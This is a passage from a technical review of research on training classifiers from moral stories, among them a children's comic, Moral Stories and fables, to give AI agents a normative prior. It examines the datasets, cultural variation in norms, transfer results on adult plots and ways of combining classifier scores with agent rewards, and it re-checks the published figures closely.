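A two-way label also leaves out the reason for the judgment. If Goofus takes a toy from a friend and lies about it, the label doesn't show whether the problem is the taking or the lying. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore tried to label each of the 819 illustrated panels with the social principle that the boy upholds or violates. They took an existing list of 54 human values, ran an existing value classifier over the comic's text, and kept the 27 it found, such as "be responsible" and "be compliant".

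They first asked people. They recruited 150 crowd workers to label 400 panels, with three workers per panel, each choosing the three principles that fitted best. The most frequent choice became the label. The workers' agreement came to a kappa of 0.54, where kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected from random answers. If chance agreement were 10%, for example, a kappa of 0.54 would mean that workers agreed about 59% of the time. Examining the disagreements, the researchers found that people understood the principles differently and that several principles often fitted the same act.

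The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the two principles that best fit each panel. They gave the model a detailed description of the picture, written by crowd workers, along with the panel's text and whether the boy had followed or violated a norm. They repeated the request five times for each panel and kept the most frequent answers. Human reviewers checked a random sample of 100 panels and accepted at least one of the two principles for 93% of them and both for 61%.

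These figures show that GPT-4o's labels are reasonable, but not that people would have chosen them. Reviewers only had to accept or reject two suggestions, which is much easier than picking from 27. GPT-4o's labels are more consistent than the crowd's partly because they come from one model instead of 150 people. The crowd's disagreement about principles is therefore missing from the data, though it was never resolved.

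Al Nahian and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 655 of the panels and tested it on the other 164. Its prediction matched GPT-4o's first choice 52.9% of the time and one of GPT-4o's two choices 74.8% of the time. Similar classifiers trained on the full text corpus get the two-way label right about 94% of the time.

Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the task. Random guessing gets a two-way label right half the time but would pick the right principle out of 27 less than 4% of the time. The training set has only about 24 panels per principle on average, and some principles must have far fewer. The classifier's F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, was 19% for the first choice and 36% for either choice. These scores are far below its accuracy, which suggests that it recognised the common principles and mostly missed the rare ones.

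Much of the remaining error comes from overlap between the principles. Gallant doing his homework before he watches television is both responsible and compliant, but only one answer counts as correct under the strict measure. Accepting either principle raised accuracy by 22 points, so many of the errors were defensible answers. Adding the picture descriptions didn't help, perhaps because they contain too much irrelevant detail, as Al Nahian and colleagues suggest.

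The researchers also gave this classifier, as input, whether each act followed or violated a norm. It can therefore help explain that judgment, but something else has to make it first.

### Stories written around a norm

Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Stories*, avoided the labelling problem by having people write stories to order. Their collection contains 12,000 stories of seven sentences each, and every sentence has a fixed role. One of the stories runs as follows, in paraphrase:

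| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a leash |
| Situation | James takes his energetic border collie on long walks |
| Intention | He wants to tire her out so that she is calm at home |
| Normative action | He walks her for an hour on the leash |
| Consequence | She drops to the floor at home, worn out |
| Divergent action | He lets her run loose during the walk |
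| Consequence | She jumps on a passer-by, who threatens to report her |

Both actions have to achieve the intention, so the format suits the agent in Pharmacy World, which could get the medicine by buying it or by stealing it. James's two walks differ only in whether he follows the norm, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising which action achieves the intention.

Emelin and colleagues took the norms from an earlier crowdsourced collection and dropped the controversial ones. Each writer chose one of three norms as a prompt. The researchers told writers to avoid loaded words such as "steal" and "praised" when describing actions, because a classifier could otherwise have learned to spot such words instead of learning the norms. Experienced writers then checked one another's work, and about 12,000 of 14,000 stories passed.

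Because the parts are separate, the researchers could test which of them a classifier needs. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to decide whether an action was normative, and tested it on held-out stories whose norms were least like the others.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action only | 84% |
| Action and norm | 92% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% |
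| All of these and the consequence | 99% |

The norm helped a lot, while adding the situation and intention helped very little. The jump to 99% is less encouraging because it reflects the writers' tendency to give good actions good outcomes and bad actions bad ones. Exceptions, such as a story in which a woman breaks a norm and gets promoted, are evidently rare. A classifier that learned to judge actions by such outcomes might approve of a theft that nobody noticed. An agent also has to choose before it knows the consequences, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

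Emelin and colleagues wanted models that could propose good actions as well as recognise them. Given a norm, a situation and an intention, their basic model wrote an action that followed or broke the norm as requested 66% of the time, compared with 95% for human writers. In the border collie example, it proposed long walks but left out the leash. The success rate rose to 89% when the system generated several actions, used a classifier to choose the best, predicted its consequences and revised it. These models were tiny compared with current ones, so the percentages matter less than the finding that checking a proposed action against the norm and its likely consequences helped.

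*Moral Stories* is larger than the comic corpus and more informative, since it labels individual acts and states the norm behind each one. Al Nahian and colleagues object that its norms are too specific to their scenarios, and that a short list of general principles is easier to train on. But their own experiment showed that a short list also leads to disagreement about which principle applies.

### Fables and their morals

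Fables seem to be another natural source, because many end with an explicit lesson. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories, each with its moral. Most come from the Western tradition, and many are Aesop's. In one fable, a wolf promises a reward to whoever removes a bone stuck in his throat. A crane reaches in with her long beak and pulls it out. When she asks for her reward, the wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head back.

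The stated moral advises readers to expect no reward for serving the wicked, but it doesn't label either animal's action as right or wrong. The word "wicked" condemns the wolf's character, so a program would still have to work out that breaking the promise was wrong and that helping a creature in pain was not. Fables often teach prudence like this, so a collection of morals can't simply replace the labels on Gallant's panels.

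Marcuzzo and colleagues used the fables to test whether language models could pick the right moral from five options. Some of the wrong options came from fables with similar characters, and others from a model that had seen only the opening of the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 84.8%, and Mistral 7B, a small model, scored lowest, at 28.4%. Guessing would give 20%. The most common mistake was choosing the moral that fitted only the opening.

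Further tests suggested that the high scores overstated the models' understanding. When the researchers replaced the correct moral with "none of the other options", no model scored above about 30%. Earlier, when asked to judge each moral separately as true or false, three of the more consistent large models had rejected 16% to 21% of the wrong morals they now chose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rejected 38%. Changing the characters, inserting irrelevant traits and adding empty sentences such as "a fact is a fact" lowered GPT-4o's score on the main test from 84% to about 72%.

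The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores shouldn't be read as limits on current systems. Better scores from newer models would be hard to interpret because the fables and their morals are widely available online, and a model may have memorized them. The researchers suggest testing with newly written stories instead. They also had to replace some of the original morals because the values in them were out of date.

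### Whose norms the stories contain

The comic is American, and Emelin and colleagues report that 98.5% of the writers who contributed to *Moral Stories* lived in the United States and about 77% were white. The comic is also written for young children, who have little need for norms about contracts or job interviews. Frazier and colleagues used plots from adult fiction to test whether a classifier can extend childhood norms to adult life.

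Frazier and colleagues propose retraining the classifier for other societies, and cultural differences are large enough to justify this. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours (such as laughing, arguing or eating) in 10 situations (such as a funeral, a library or a party). Societies that put more weight on care and liberty than on loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but stricter about behaviour that bothers others in a particular situation.

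This pattern is a problem for adapting a classifier by making it generally stricter or more lenient, since one society can be more relaxed than another about kissing but less relaxed about noise. Norms also change over time. In the 26 societies where the researchers could compare their results with a study from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. A corpus that ends in 2017 will therefore become outdated, as the strips from before 1995 did.

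The harder part of retraining is finding a labelled corpus from the other society. Frazier and colleagues turned to the comic because labelled stories were scarce even in English, and few cultures are likely to have an equivalent of *Goofus and Gallant*, in which every act is marked as right or wrong. One alternative is to translate an existing corpus. For *Histoires Morales*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate *Moral Stories* into French, and native speakers corrected samples of the output. The translation also adapted names and currency, changing Todd to Tanguy and a one-dollar tip to one euro. Four French annotators then checked a sample of 500 norms. For 98% of them, at most one annotator objected.

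That is good evidence that many everyday norms hold in both countries. But France and the United States are fairly similar societies, and the test could only find American norms that the French reject, not French norms that no American writer had included. Leteno and colleagues say they didn't set out to adapt the morality of the stories. Converting the currency of a tip, for example, doesn't show whether a French customer would leave one.

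A language model might instead supply the missing labels for each society, as GPT-4o did for the comic's principles, but recent evidence is discouraging. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the survey's average ratings for each society. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey ratings averaged only 0.23 to 0.33 across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

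The models did better on questions about kissing and flirting than on questions about talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's answers were second closest to its estimates for the United States. A classifier trained on labels from these models would probably understate the differences between societies and make the most mistakes on the most ordinary behaviour.

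Readers can draw different lessons from even a well-chosen story. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, give the example of the ant who refuses to share food with the idle grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share. To measure such differences, Wu and Piper translated summaries of 14 novels from different countries, each into 14 languages, and collected 588 morals from readers in the matching countries.

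The morals that two readers drew from the same story had an average similarity of 0.42, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, when the readers used different languages. The average was only 0.011 higher when they used the same language, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers disagreed a good deal, but the differences were mostly between individuals rather than languages. The study used one novel per culture and three readers per translation, so it could easily have missed subtler cultural patterns. Nearly all the language models varied less across languages than people did, and the two exceptions were small models that wrote poorer morals.

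A normative prior therefore depends on who labels the stories as well as on which stories are chosen. This problem is small for the comic because its editors built the intended reading into the characters. Someone who collected folktales from another society would have to ask its members what the tales teach, and would often get more than one answer.

### What a single sentence can't show

A classifier that reads one sentence at a time misses the surrounding context, and it has to give a single label even when a sentence describes both good and bad behavior. In one panel, a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken his camera, and says he is sorry. Breaking the camera was bad, but admitting it was good. Al Nahian and colleagues report that their model struggles with such cases.

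In *Moral Stories*, adding the situation and intention raised accuracy by only one point once the classifier had the norm. This may understate how much context matters, because the writers knew which norm each action was supposed to follow or break and probably made this clear in the sentence. A game or a robot's log isn't written to show which norm an action follows or breaks. "He laughs" is fine at a party but offensive at a funeral, so whoever describes the agent's actions has to know which details matter.

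Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, explain why context is a deeper problem for some norms when a program uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. They describe a case in which the right action in one state depends on how the agent got there. Suppose a customer who has just eaten should pay at the till, while one who paid in advance should walk past it. If the program represents both situations as "at the till", any reward it infers can be maximised by always doing the same thing there. In their example the two cases alternate, so an agent that always does the same thing breaks a norm half the time.

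Adding the relevant history to the state, as Quixote's trajectory tree did, solves this problem. Like the inferred reward, a classifier that reads one sentence can't account for an earlier payment unless the sentence mentions it.

Arnold and colleagues object more broadly that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's intentions, their reasons, the norms they are following or what they would have done in other circumstances. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand, for example, are different actions that may follow the same norm. Behaviour is also a poor guide when the people being observed behave badly. The researchers describe a simulated shop where an agent can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, and getting caught costs 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better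 choice for the agent whenever that chance is below 30%. A program that learned from watching such agents would learn to steal too.

Stories address part of Arnold and colleagues' criticism. The comic marks its bad examples as bad and shows what a better-behaved boy does. *Moral Stories* gives the intention, the norm and the alternative action. Arnold and colleagues mention Riedl and Harrison's use of narrative as an attempt to train on richer material. But a classifier that processes the panels one at a time and returns only a score for each label discards most of this information before it reaches the agent.

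They propose writing norms explicitly in logic and letting the agent maximise its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. A person can inspect and correct such norms, which can also refer to earlier events. In a later paper, *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the purpose behind a norm, and that capturing this purpose takes common-sense inference as well as data. For example, a classifier trained on the border collie story might well flag a dog running loose in a fenced dog park as a violation, and a logical rule containing only "keep pets on a leash" certainly would.

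### Reversing the labels

Anyone who can train a classifier to prefer Gallant can also train one to prefer Goofus. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that such a classifier could push a robot or a text generator toward harmful behaviour. They argue that the classifier is meant to supplement learning from demonstrations, and that enough good demonstrations could correct a bad prior. This might help against an accidental error, but someone who reversed the labels on purpose would have no reason to provide good demonstrations.

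Leteno and colleagues found that the risk extends to language models. Using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they easily shifted models toward either the moral or the immoral actions in their stories. Emelin and colleagues recognise the same danger in *Moral Stories*, but defend including the divergent actions because cooperative agents need explicit examples of what to avoid. Leaving those actions out would make the collection harder to misuse, but a classifier trained only on Gallant's actions would have no examples of the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

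## Training the classifier and testing it on unfamiliar stories

Frazier and colleagues trained several classifiers on half of the comic's 1,387 texts, then tested them on the other half and on plots from adult fiction. The second test matters more for a normative prior, because few of the tasks an agent might face resemble a children's comic. The best classifier labelled 91% of the unseen comic texts correctly, but the results on adult plots were much weaker. In one case, a program that always gave the same answer would have scored slightly higher.

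### From a sentence to two scores

The best classifier used BERT, a language model that splits a sentence into words and word fragments and represents each one as a vector. It then recalculates every vector several times using the others, so "helps" gets different vectors in "he helps his sister" and "he helps himself to her dessert". The vector of a special marker added to the sentence serves as a summary of the whole sentence. A final layer turns this summary into two logits, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative".

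During training, the program converts the logits into probabilities, compares them with the correct label and adjusts the weights in BERT and the final layer so that the correct label scores higher. This further training of an existing model is called *fine-tuning*. Performance peaked after six passes through the training texts. Frazier and colleagues don't describe a separate set of texts for deciding when to stop. If they used the test scores to decide, the reported results slightly overstate the classifier's performance.

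The researchers compared BERT with three other designs. XLNet, like BERT, is a language model that had already learned general English. The bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) processes a sentence word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary. The deep pyramid convolutional network (DPCNN) detects patterns in short stretches of text and combines them over longer stretches, and its inventors designed it to detect sentiment. The BiLSTM and DPCNN lacked the broad training of BERT and XLNet, so they had to learn most of what they needed from about 690 short texts.

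### How to score a classifier

With "normative" as the positive label, a true positive (TP) is a normative sentence that the classifier labels normative, and a false positive (FP) is a non-normative sentence that it labels normative. A true negative (TN) is a non-normative sentence that it labels correctly, and a false negative (FN) is a normative sentence that it rejects. Three common measures follow from these counts:

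accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of "normative" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of normative sentences that the classifier finds.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy is unreliable when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 sentences are non-normative, a program that always answers "non-normative" is 90% accurate without having learned anything about the sentences. The accuracy of such a program is called the *majority baseline*. Chicco and Jurman recommend a measure that uses all four counts in a more balanced way:

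MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the predicted and true labels. It runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Random guessing scores 0 on average. If a classifier gives every sentence the same label, the formula gives 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman show can sensibly be treated as 0. A classifier must do well on both kinds of sentence to get a high MCC.

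### Results on the comic

About half of the comic's test texts are about Goofus and half are about Gallant, so the majority baseline is about 50% and accuracy is a fair measure.

| Who or what labelled the texts | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the comic | 90.8% | 0.82 |
| XLNet, trained on the comic | 84.6% | 0.70 |
| People | 81.8% | about 0.65 |
| DPCNN | 75.4% | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM | 68.7% | 0.42 |
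| BERT, not trained on the comic | 61.4% | 0.27 |
| XLNet, not trained on the comic | 60.6% | 0.21 |

The paper prints an MCC of 0.277 for people, but this doesn't fit their accuracy, precision and recall, which imply about 0.65.

Training on the comic raised BERT's result from 61.4% to 90.8%. Before that training, the final layer had not learned which score stood for which label, so one would expect a result not far from 50%.

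BERT was better than people at predicting what the editors of one comic approve of, which is a narrower skill than knowing social norms. Frazier and colleagues asked 20 participants to label the texts and to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. When the participants called something normative, they agreed with the comic 92.5% of the time, but they labelled about 23% of Gallant's acts non-normative. Gallant is an unusually good child, and some of Gallant's conduct may well surprise an adult. BERT had also trained on nearly 700 of the editors' labels, while the participants relied on their general sense of what is normal. The printed figures also imply that about 62% of the texts shown to people were normative, compared with 51% of BERT's, so the two apparently didn't judge the same set.

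In the 2025 corpus paper, Al Nahian and colleagues trained new classifiers on 832 of the texts and tested them on the other 555. BERT labelled 94.05% correctly, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, labelled 93.69% correctly, a difference of two texts.

### Norms and sentiment

Goofus grabs, shouts and breaks things, while Gallant shares and thanks people, so a classifier might tell them apart by tone alone. Al Nahian and colleagues tested this with an existing sentiment model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It classified only 62.46% of the comic texts correctly and recognised only 52% of Gallant's.

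Tone therefore gives some information about norms, but far too little to replace a classifier trained on them. The comparison is somewhat uneven because BERT had trained on the comic and the sentiment model had not. Even so, some texts would mislead any program that relied on tone. For example, the boy who admits that he broke his father's camera is behaving well, although his sentence contains damage and regret.

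Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, found an even weaker link between normativity and sentiment. They labelled 300 sentences from science-fiction plots and 300 written by a language model for both. The two labels matched for only 53% of the sentences, close to the 50% expected if the labels were unrelated and each split the sentences evenly. One of their non-normative examples describes a man who considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy, but "superior" and "wealthy" are not negative words. Some of the mismatches must be labelling errors, because programs supplied both sets of labels and the sentiment labels came from a dictionary that scores individual words.

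### The drop on illustrated panels

In the 2025 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues also trained and tested classifiers on only the 819 panels that have pictures. On these, BERT's accuracy from the text alone fell to 72.9%, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 94%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. A classifier that used only the pictures reached 72.3%, and one that used both reached 76.8%.

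The smaller training set can't be the whole reason, because BERT trained on 655 panels here and reached 90.8% in 2019 with only slightly more.

The classifier trained on the full corpus had little trouble with text from illustrated panels, which suggests that this text usually makes enough sense without its picture. Illustrated panels make up 59% of the corpus, so if Al Nahian and colleagues split it at random, about 328 of the 555 test texts came from such panels. BERT made only 33 errors on that test. Even if all 33 were on illustrated panels, it labelled about 90% of those panels correctly.

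The cause is therefore more likely to be how the researchers divided the data or trained the models. Fine-tuning BERT on a few hundred examples sometimes gives poor results. The full corpus may also contain closely related texts, for instance from the same strip, with some in the training set and others in the test set. If so, the illustrated panels may have been the better test, and 94% would overstate what BERT had learned about norms. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but keeping each strip entirely in either the training set or the test set would settle it.

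The illustrated test is also small. The paper gives its size as 164 panels, but the reported percentages match a total of 155, of which 91 were normative. A classifier that always answered "normative" would have been right 59% of the time. Adding the pictures raised correct answers from 113 to 119, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

### Two collections of adult plots

For the transfer tests, Frazier and colleagues needed stories unlike the comic, with labels to check the answers against. They chose two sources.

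*Plotto* is a handbook for fiction writers, first published in 1928, that catalogues plot events. Frazier and colleagues took 1,462 of these events and removed the openly racist or misogynistic ones, which left 900. In one normative example, a man learns that his friend has been accused of a crime and tries to prove the friend's innocence. In a non-normative one, a man deep in debt forges a friend's signature.

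The second source was a set of plot summaries from fan sites about *Star Wars*, *Star Trek*, *Doctor Who* and *Babylon 5*. Of 4,592 sentences, the researchers kept those in which characters do something, split any that contained both good and bad behaviour, and ended up with 800 events. Many of these have little moral content. In one normative example, two characters travel back to a planet to report what happened.

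Five American crowd workers labelled each event, again using the prompt about surprising behaviour. For science fiction, the researchers asked them to judge by the standards of the fictional universe. Asking about surprise confuses typical conduct with approved conduct, a problem that also affected the plot-matching systems. Readers expect treachery from a villain, for example, but may be surprised when a stranger makes a heroic sacrifice.

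The researchers then dropped the events that workers disagreed about. A *Plotto* event stayed if no more than one of the five workers dissented, which left 555. A science-fiction event stayed only if all five agreed, which left 445. The tests therefore exclude the hard cases, which made up 38% of the *Plotto* events and 44% of the science-fiction events. An agent can't skip the situations that people disagree about, so its classifier would probably make more errors than it did in these tests.

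The *Plotto* rule also lets through some noise. If five workers chose labels by tossing coins, at least four would agree 37.5% of the time, and all five only about 6% of the time. A few of the *Plotto* labels may therefore reflect chance rather than consensus, which would lower the score of even a perfect classifier.

### Comparison with a constant answer

Frazier and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. In *zero-shot transfer*, the classifier trains only on the comic before labelling the new events. In the fine-tuned version, it also trains on some labelled events from the new collection. Zero-shot transfer is the relevant test for a normative prior, because an agent in a new task normally has no labelled examples of how to behave there.

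On *Plotto*, zero-shot BERT was 74.1% accurate. The paper treats this as evidence of a strong prior, but it doesn't report how many events belonged to each class, and without that number the accuracy means little. Fortunately, the accuracy A, precision P and recall R together determine the share of positive events, π. The missed positives make up π(1 − R) of all events, and the false positives make up πR(1 − P)/P. These are all the errors there are, so they must add up to 1 − A:

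π = (1 − A) / [1 − R + R(1 − P)/P]

On *Plotto*, BERT's accuracy (A) is 0.741, its precision (P) is 0.494 and its recall (R) is 0.535. The share of normative events, π, is therefore 0.259 / (0.465 + 0.548), or about 0.256. The whole numbers that fit are 71 normative events in a test set of 278, which is half of the 555, rounded up. Always answering "non-normative" would have been right 207 times (74.5%), compared with 206 for BERT.

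The same method gives 140 normative events out of 223 for science fiction. The counts in the table below come from this calculation, and the MCC values are rounded from the published ones.

| Test set | Classifier | Correct | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | Always "non-normative" | 207 of 278 | 74.5% | 0 |
| *Plotto* | BERT, zero-shot | 206 | 74.1% | 0.34 |
| *Plotto* | XLNet, zero-shot | 151 | 54.3% | 0.31 |
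| *Plotto* | BERT, fine-tuned | 233 | 83.8% | 0.54 |
| *Plotto* | XLNet, fine-tuned | 233 | 83.8% | 0.55 |
| Science fiction | Always "normative" | 140 of 223 | 62.8% | 0 |
| Science fiction | BERT, zero-shot | 145 | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| Science fiction | XLNet, zero-shot | 163 | 73.1% | 0.43 |
| Science fiction | BERT, fine-tuned | 195 | 87.4% | 0.75 |
| Science fiction | XLNet, fine-tuned | 187 | 83.9% | 0.66 |

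BERT still learned something useful from the comic. It labelled 77 of the *Plotto* events normative, and 38 of them were. Picking 77 events at random would have found about 20. An MCC of 0.34 on 278 events is also far too high to be luck. The constant answer has an unfair advantage, because choosing it requires knowing which label is more common. Someone who always answered "normative" on *Plotto* would have been right only 25.5% of the time.

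BERT's labels were still too unreliable to guide an agent without other safeguards. When it labelled a *Plotto* event normative, it was wrong slightly more often than right. It mislabelled 39 of the 207 non-normative events as normative, or about one in five.

XLNet had almost the same MCC as BERT on *Plotto* but was 20 points less accurate. It labelled 186 of the 278 events normative, which included 65 of the 71 that were normative and 121 false positives. The two models distinguished good events from bad about equally well, but drew the line between them in different places. Both had been trained on a comic in which half of all acts are good, whereas three quarters of *Plotto*'s events are bad, as might be expected in a book built on the theory that plots need conflict.

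On science fiction, BERT erred in the other direction, rejecting 66 of the 140 normative events, and beat the constant answer by only five. XLNet beat the constant answer by 23, the best zero-shot result in the paper. Someone with a new task and no labels couldn't have known to use BERT for *Plotto* and XLNet for science fiction, so quoting the better model's result for each collection makes zero-shot transfer look more dependable than it was.

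Fine-tuning helped a great deal. It took fewer than 300 labelled events from each collection, if the researchers trained on the halves they didn't test on. But the paper doesn't report how well BERT would have done after training on those events alone, without the comic, so the fine-tuned scores don't show how much the comic contributed. Accuracy alone can also be misleading. After fine-tuning on *Plotto*, the DPCNN reached 74.8% accuracy, slightly higher than zero-shot BERT. But its MCC was only 0.10, so it had learned to answer "non-normative" almost every time.

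A year later, Peng and colleagues tried the comic-trained classifier zero-shot on ROCstories, a collection of 52,666 five-sentence stories about everyday life, and reported that it "did not transfer well". They then trained BERT on new labels for these stories, without the comic, and this classifier was 94.56% accurate. Like most of what an agent does, most events in ROCstories, such as going for a jog, are neither good nor bad, but the comic contains almost no neutral acts. This difference may explain the poor transfer, which is otherwise surprising because a story about taking a test at school is much closer to the comic than a space battle is.

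### Fine-tuned results cited as zero-shot

In their 2021 paper on steering agents, Al Nahian and colleagues state that the classifier reached "83% and 85% on zero-shot transfer tasks", but the zero-shot accuracies in the original paper were 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% or 73.1% on science fiction, depending on the model. The 83% figure matches only the fine-tuned results. No accuracy of 85% appears in the original paper, although fine-tuned BERT's recall on science fiction was 0.85.

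A revision between versions doesn't explain the discrepancy. The paper first appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and then at a conference on AI, ethics and society in February 2020, with Al Nahian instead of Frazier listed as first author. The conference version has the same tables and numbers, and labels the zero-shot and fine-tuned results just as clearly. Its text describes zero-shot transfer more modestly, saying that the model "performs adequately".

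The citation error matters because the 2021 agents relied on zero-shot transfer. Their classifier was trained on the comic and then used to classify actions in game worlds, one of which involves a bank robbery. The cited figure implies that it would misclassify about one action in six, but the original tables suggest an error rate between a quarter and a third, on events that people found easy to judge.

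### Later evidence on transfer

Since 2020, researchers have mostly studied transfer on a different task, in which classifiers detect the types of moral concern a text involves. The types come from *moral foundations theory* and include care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Detecting these concerns differs from judging whether an act is acceptable, so the evidence is indirect, but the models and the difficulty are similar.

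*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the poor transfer. In its data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both come under authority, but the descriptions have almost nothing in common. A language model places texts close together when they use words in similar ways, so it is unlikely to group these two. Liu and colleagues argue that a classifier will usually get a new case right only if it has trained on a similar one. They found that BERT learned some of its training examples almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Adding training examples, up to 210,000, did not improve accuracy on one collection and barely improved it on another, while accuracy on a sentiment task kept rising. If they are right, a larger comic corpus would do little to help an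 agent in a bank unless some of the strips resembled what happens in banks.

The choice of training material also matters. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models on posts from one social network and tested them on another. The F1 score fell by 14.9% when models trained on Twitter were tested on Reddit, but by only 1.5% in the reverse direction. Tweets are short, while Reddit comments can be any length, so the Reddit models may have trained on more varied language. The comic is closer to Twitter because its texts are brief and written in a single style. The models detected authority least consistently across the two networks, which is a concern for the comic because it often shows children obeying or defying adults.

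General-purpose language models now offer an alternative to fine-tuning. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prompted such models to label a text for all the moral foundations at once. Prompting did better than a fine-tuned classifier called Mformer on new kinds of text, but worse on the kinds Mformer had trained on. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) lists results for both as AUC, the chance that a text with a given label scores higher than one without it. On tweets, which Mformer had trained on, it scored 0.89 and the prompted model 0.77. On short descriptions of wrongdoing, which were new to Mformer, it scored 0.81 and the prompted model 0.96.

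Fu and Rizoiu's classifier, CHARM, shows the same boundary problem as BERT and XLNet on *Plotto*. It was trained on tweets and not on debate arguments, yet its AUC was 0.87 on both. Its F1 score, which depends on where the classifier sets the boundary between labels, was 0.72 on tweets and 0.54 on the arguments. Part of that gap may come from how common each label is, but the results still suggest that a classifier can rank unfamiliar texts well even when its yes-or-no answers are poor. An agent that compares the scores of its available actions may therefore benefit more from an imperfect classifier than the accuracy figures imply.

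General models have also done better against people than BERT did, and on a much broader test. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate behaviours are in different settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, and asked language models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any participant did, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them. The comparison somewhat favoured the models, because they were predicting the average while each person was giving an individual opinion. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of about 3 out of 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated at nearly 8.

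None of these models needed *Goofus and Gallant* to learn American norms, so by 2025 a classifier trained on the comic was no longer the obvious choice for an American agent. Labelled local stories could still be worth collecting for other societies. Eriksson and colleagues asked four language models, including GPT-5, about everyday norms in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, using both English and Arabic. In neither language did any model reproduce the differences the survey had found between the two countries.

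## Three formulas that let the classifier steer the agent

The comic-trained classifier gives each sentence two scores, but an agent has to choose a command. In their 2021 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways to use the scores to guide that choice. Two multiply the classifier's output by the task reward, and the third multiplies it by the agent's own scores for the available commands. Multiplication is an awkward way to combine these signals because it can cancel or even reverse the classifier's contribution.

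### From a command to a score

The researchers built their test worlds with TextWorld, a toolkit for making text games. At each step the agent receives a description of the room, a list of what it carries, facts such as whether a drawer is open, and the game's response to its last command. TextWorld also lists the commands possible at that moment, and the agent picks one instead of composing its own word by word, since the researchers weren't trying to teach it to write.

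A bare command such as "aid" gives the classifier very little information. Crowd workers therefore wrote three longer sentences for each command, called *action elaborations*, and the program picks one at random each time. Using outside writers also kept the researchers from wording the actions in a way that favoured their method. For each elaboration, the classifier returns the logits L_norm (for "normative") and L_non (for "non-normative").

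The difference between the logits, d = L_norm − L_non, determines the probability p that the classifier assigns to "normative":

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The probability is 0.88 when L_norm − L_non is 2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is −2. L_norm alone doesn't determine the probability. If L_norm is 1, the probability is 0.88 when L_non is −1 but only 0.12 when L_non is 3.

The agent itself is an advantage actor-critic. Training changes the actor's weights θ after each step by

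Δθ = α · ∇ log π(s, a) · A(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the chosen action, ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it, and A(s, a) is the advantage, which depends on the reward. The classifier can therefore influence the agent through the reward or through the choice of action. The first two designs, GG-pos and GG-mix, change the reward. The third, GG-shaped, changes the choice. (GG stands for *Goofus and Gallant*.)

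### Multiplying the reward

GG-pos is the simplest design:

R = R_env × L_norm

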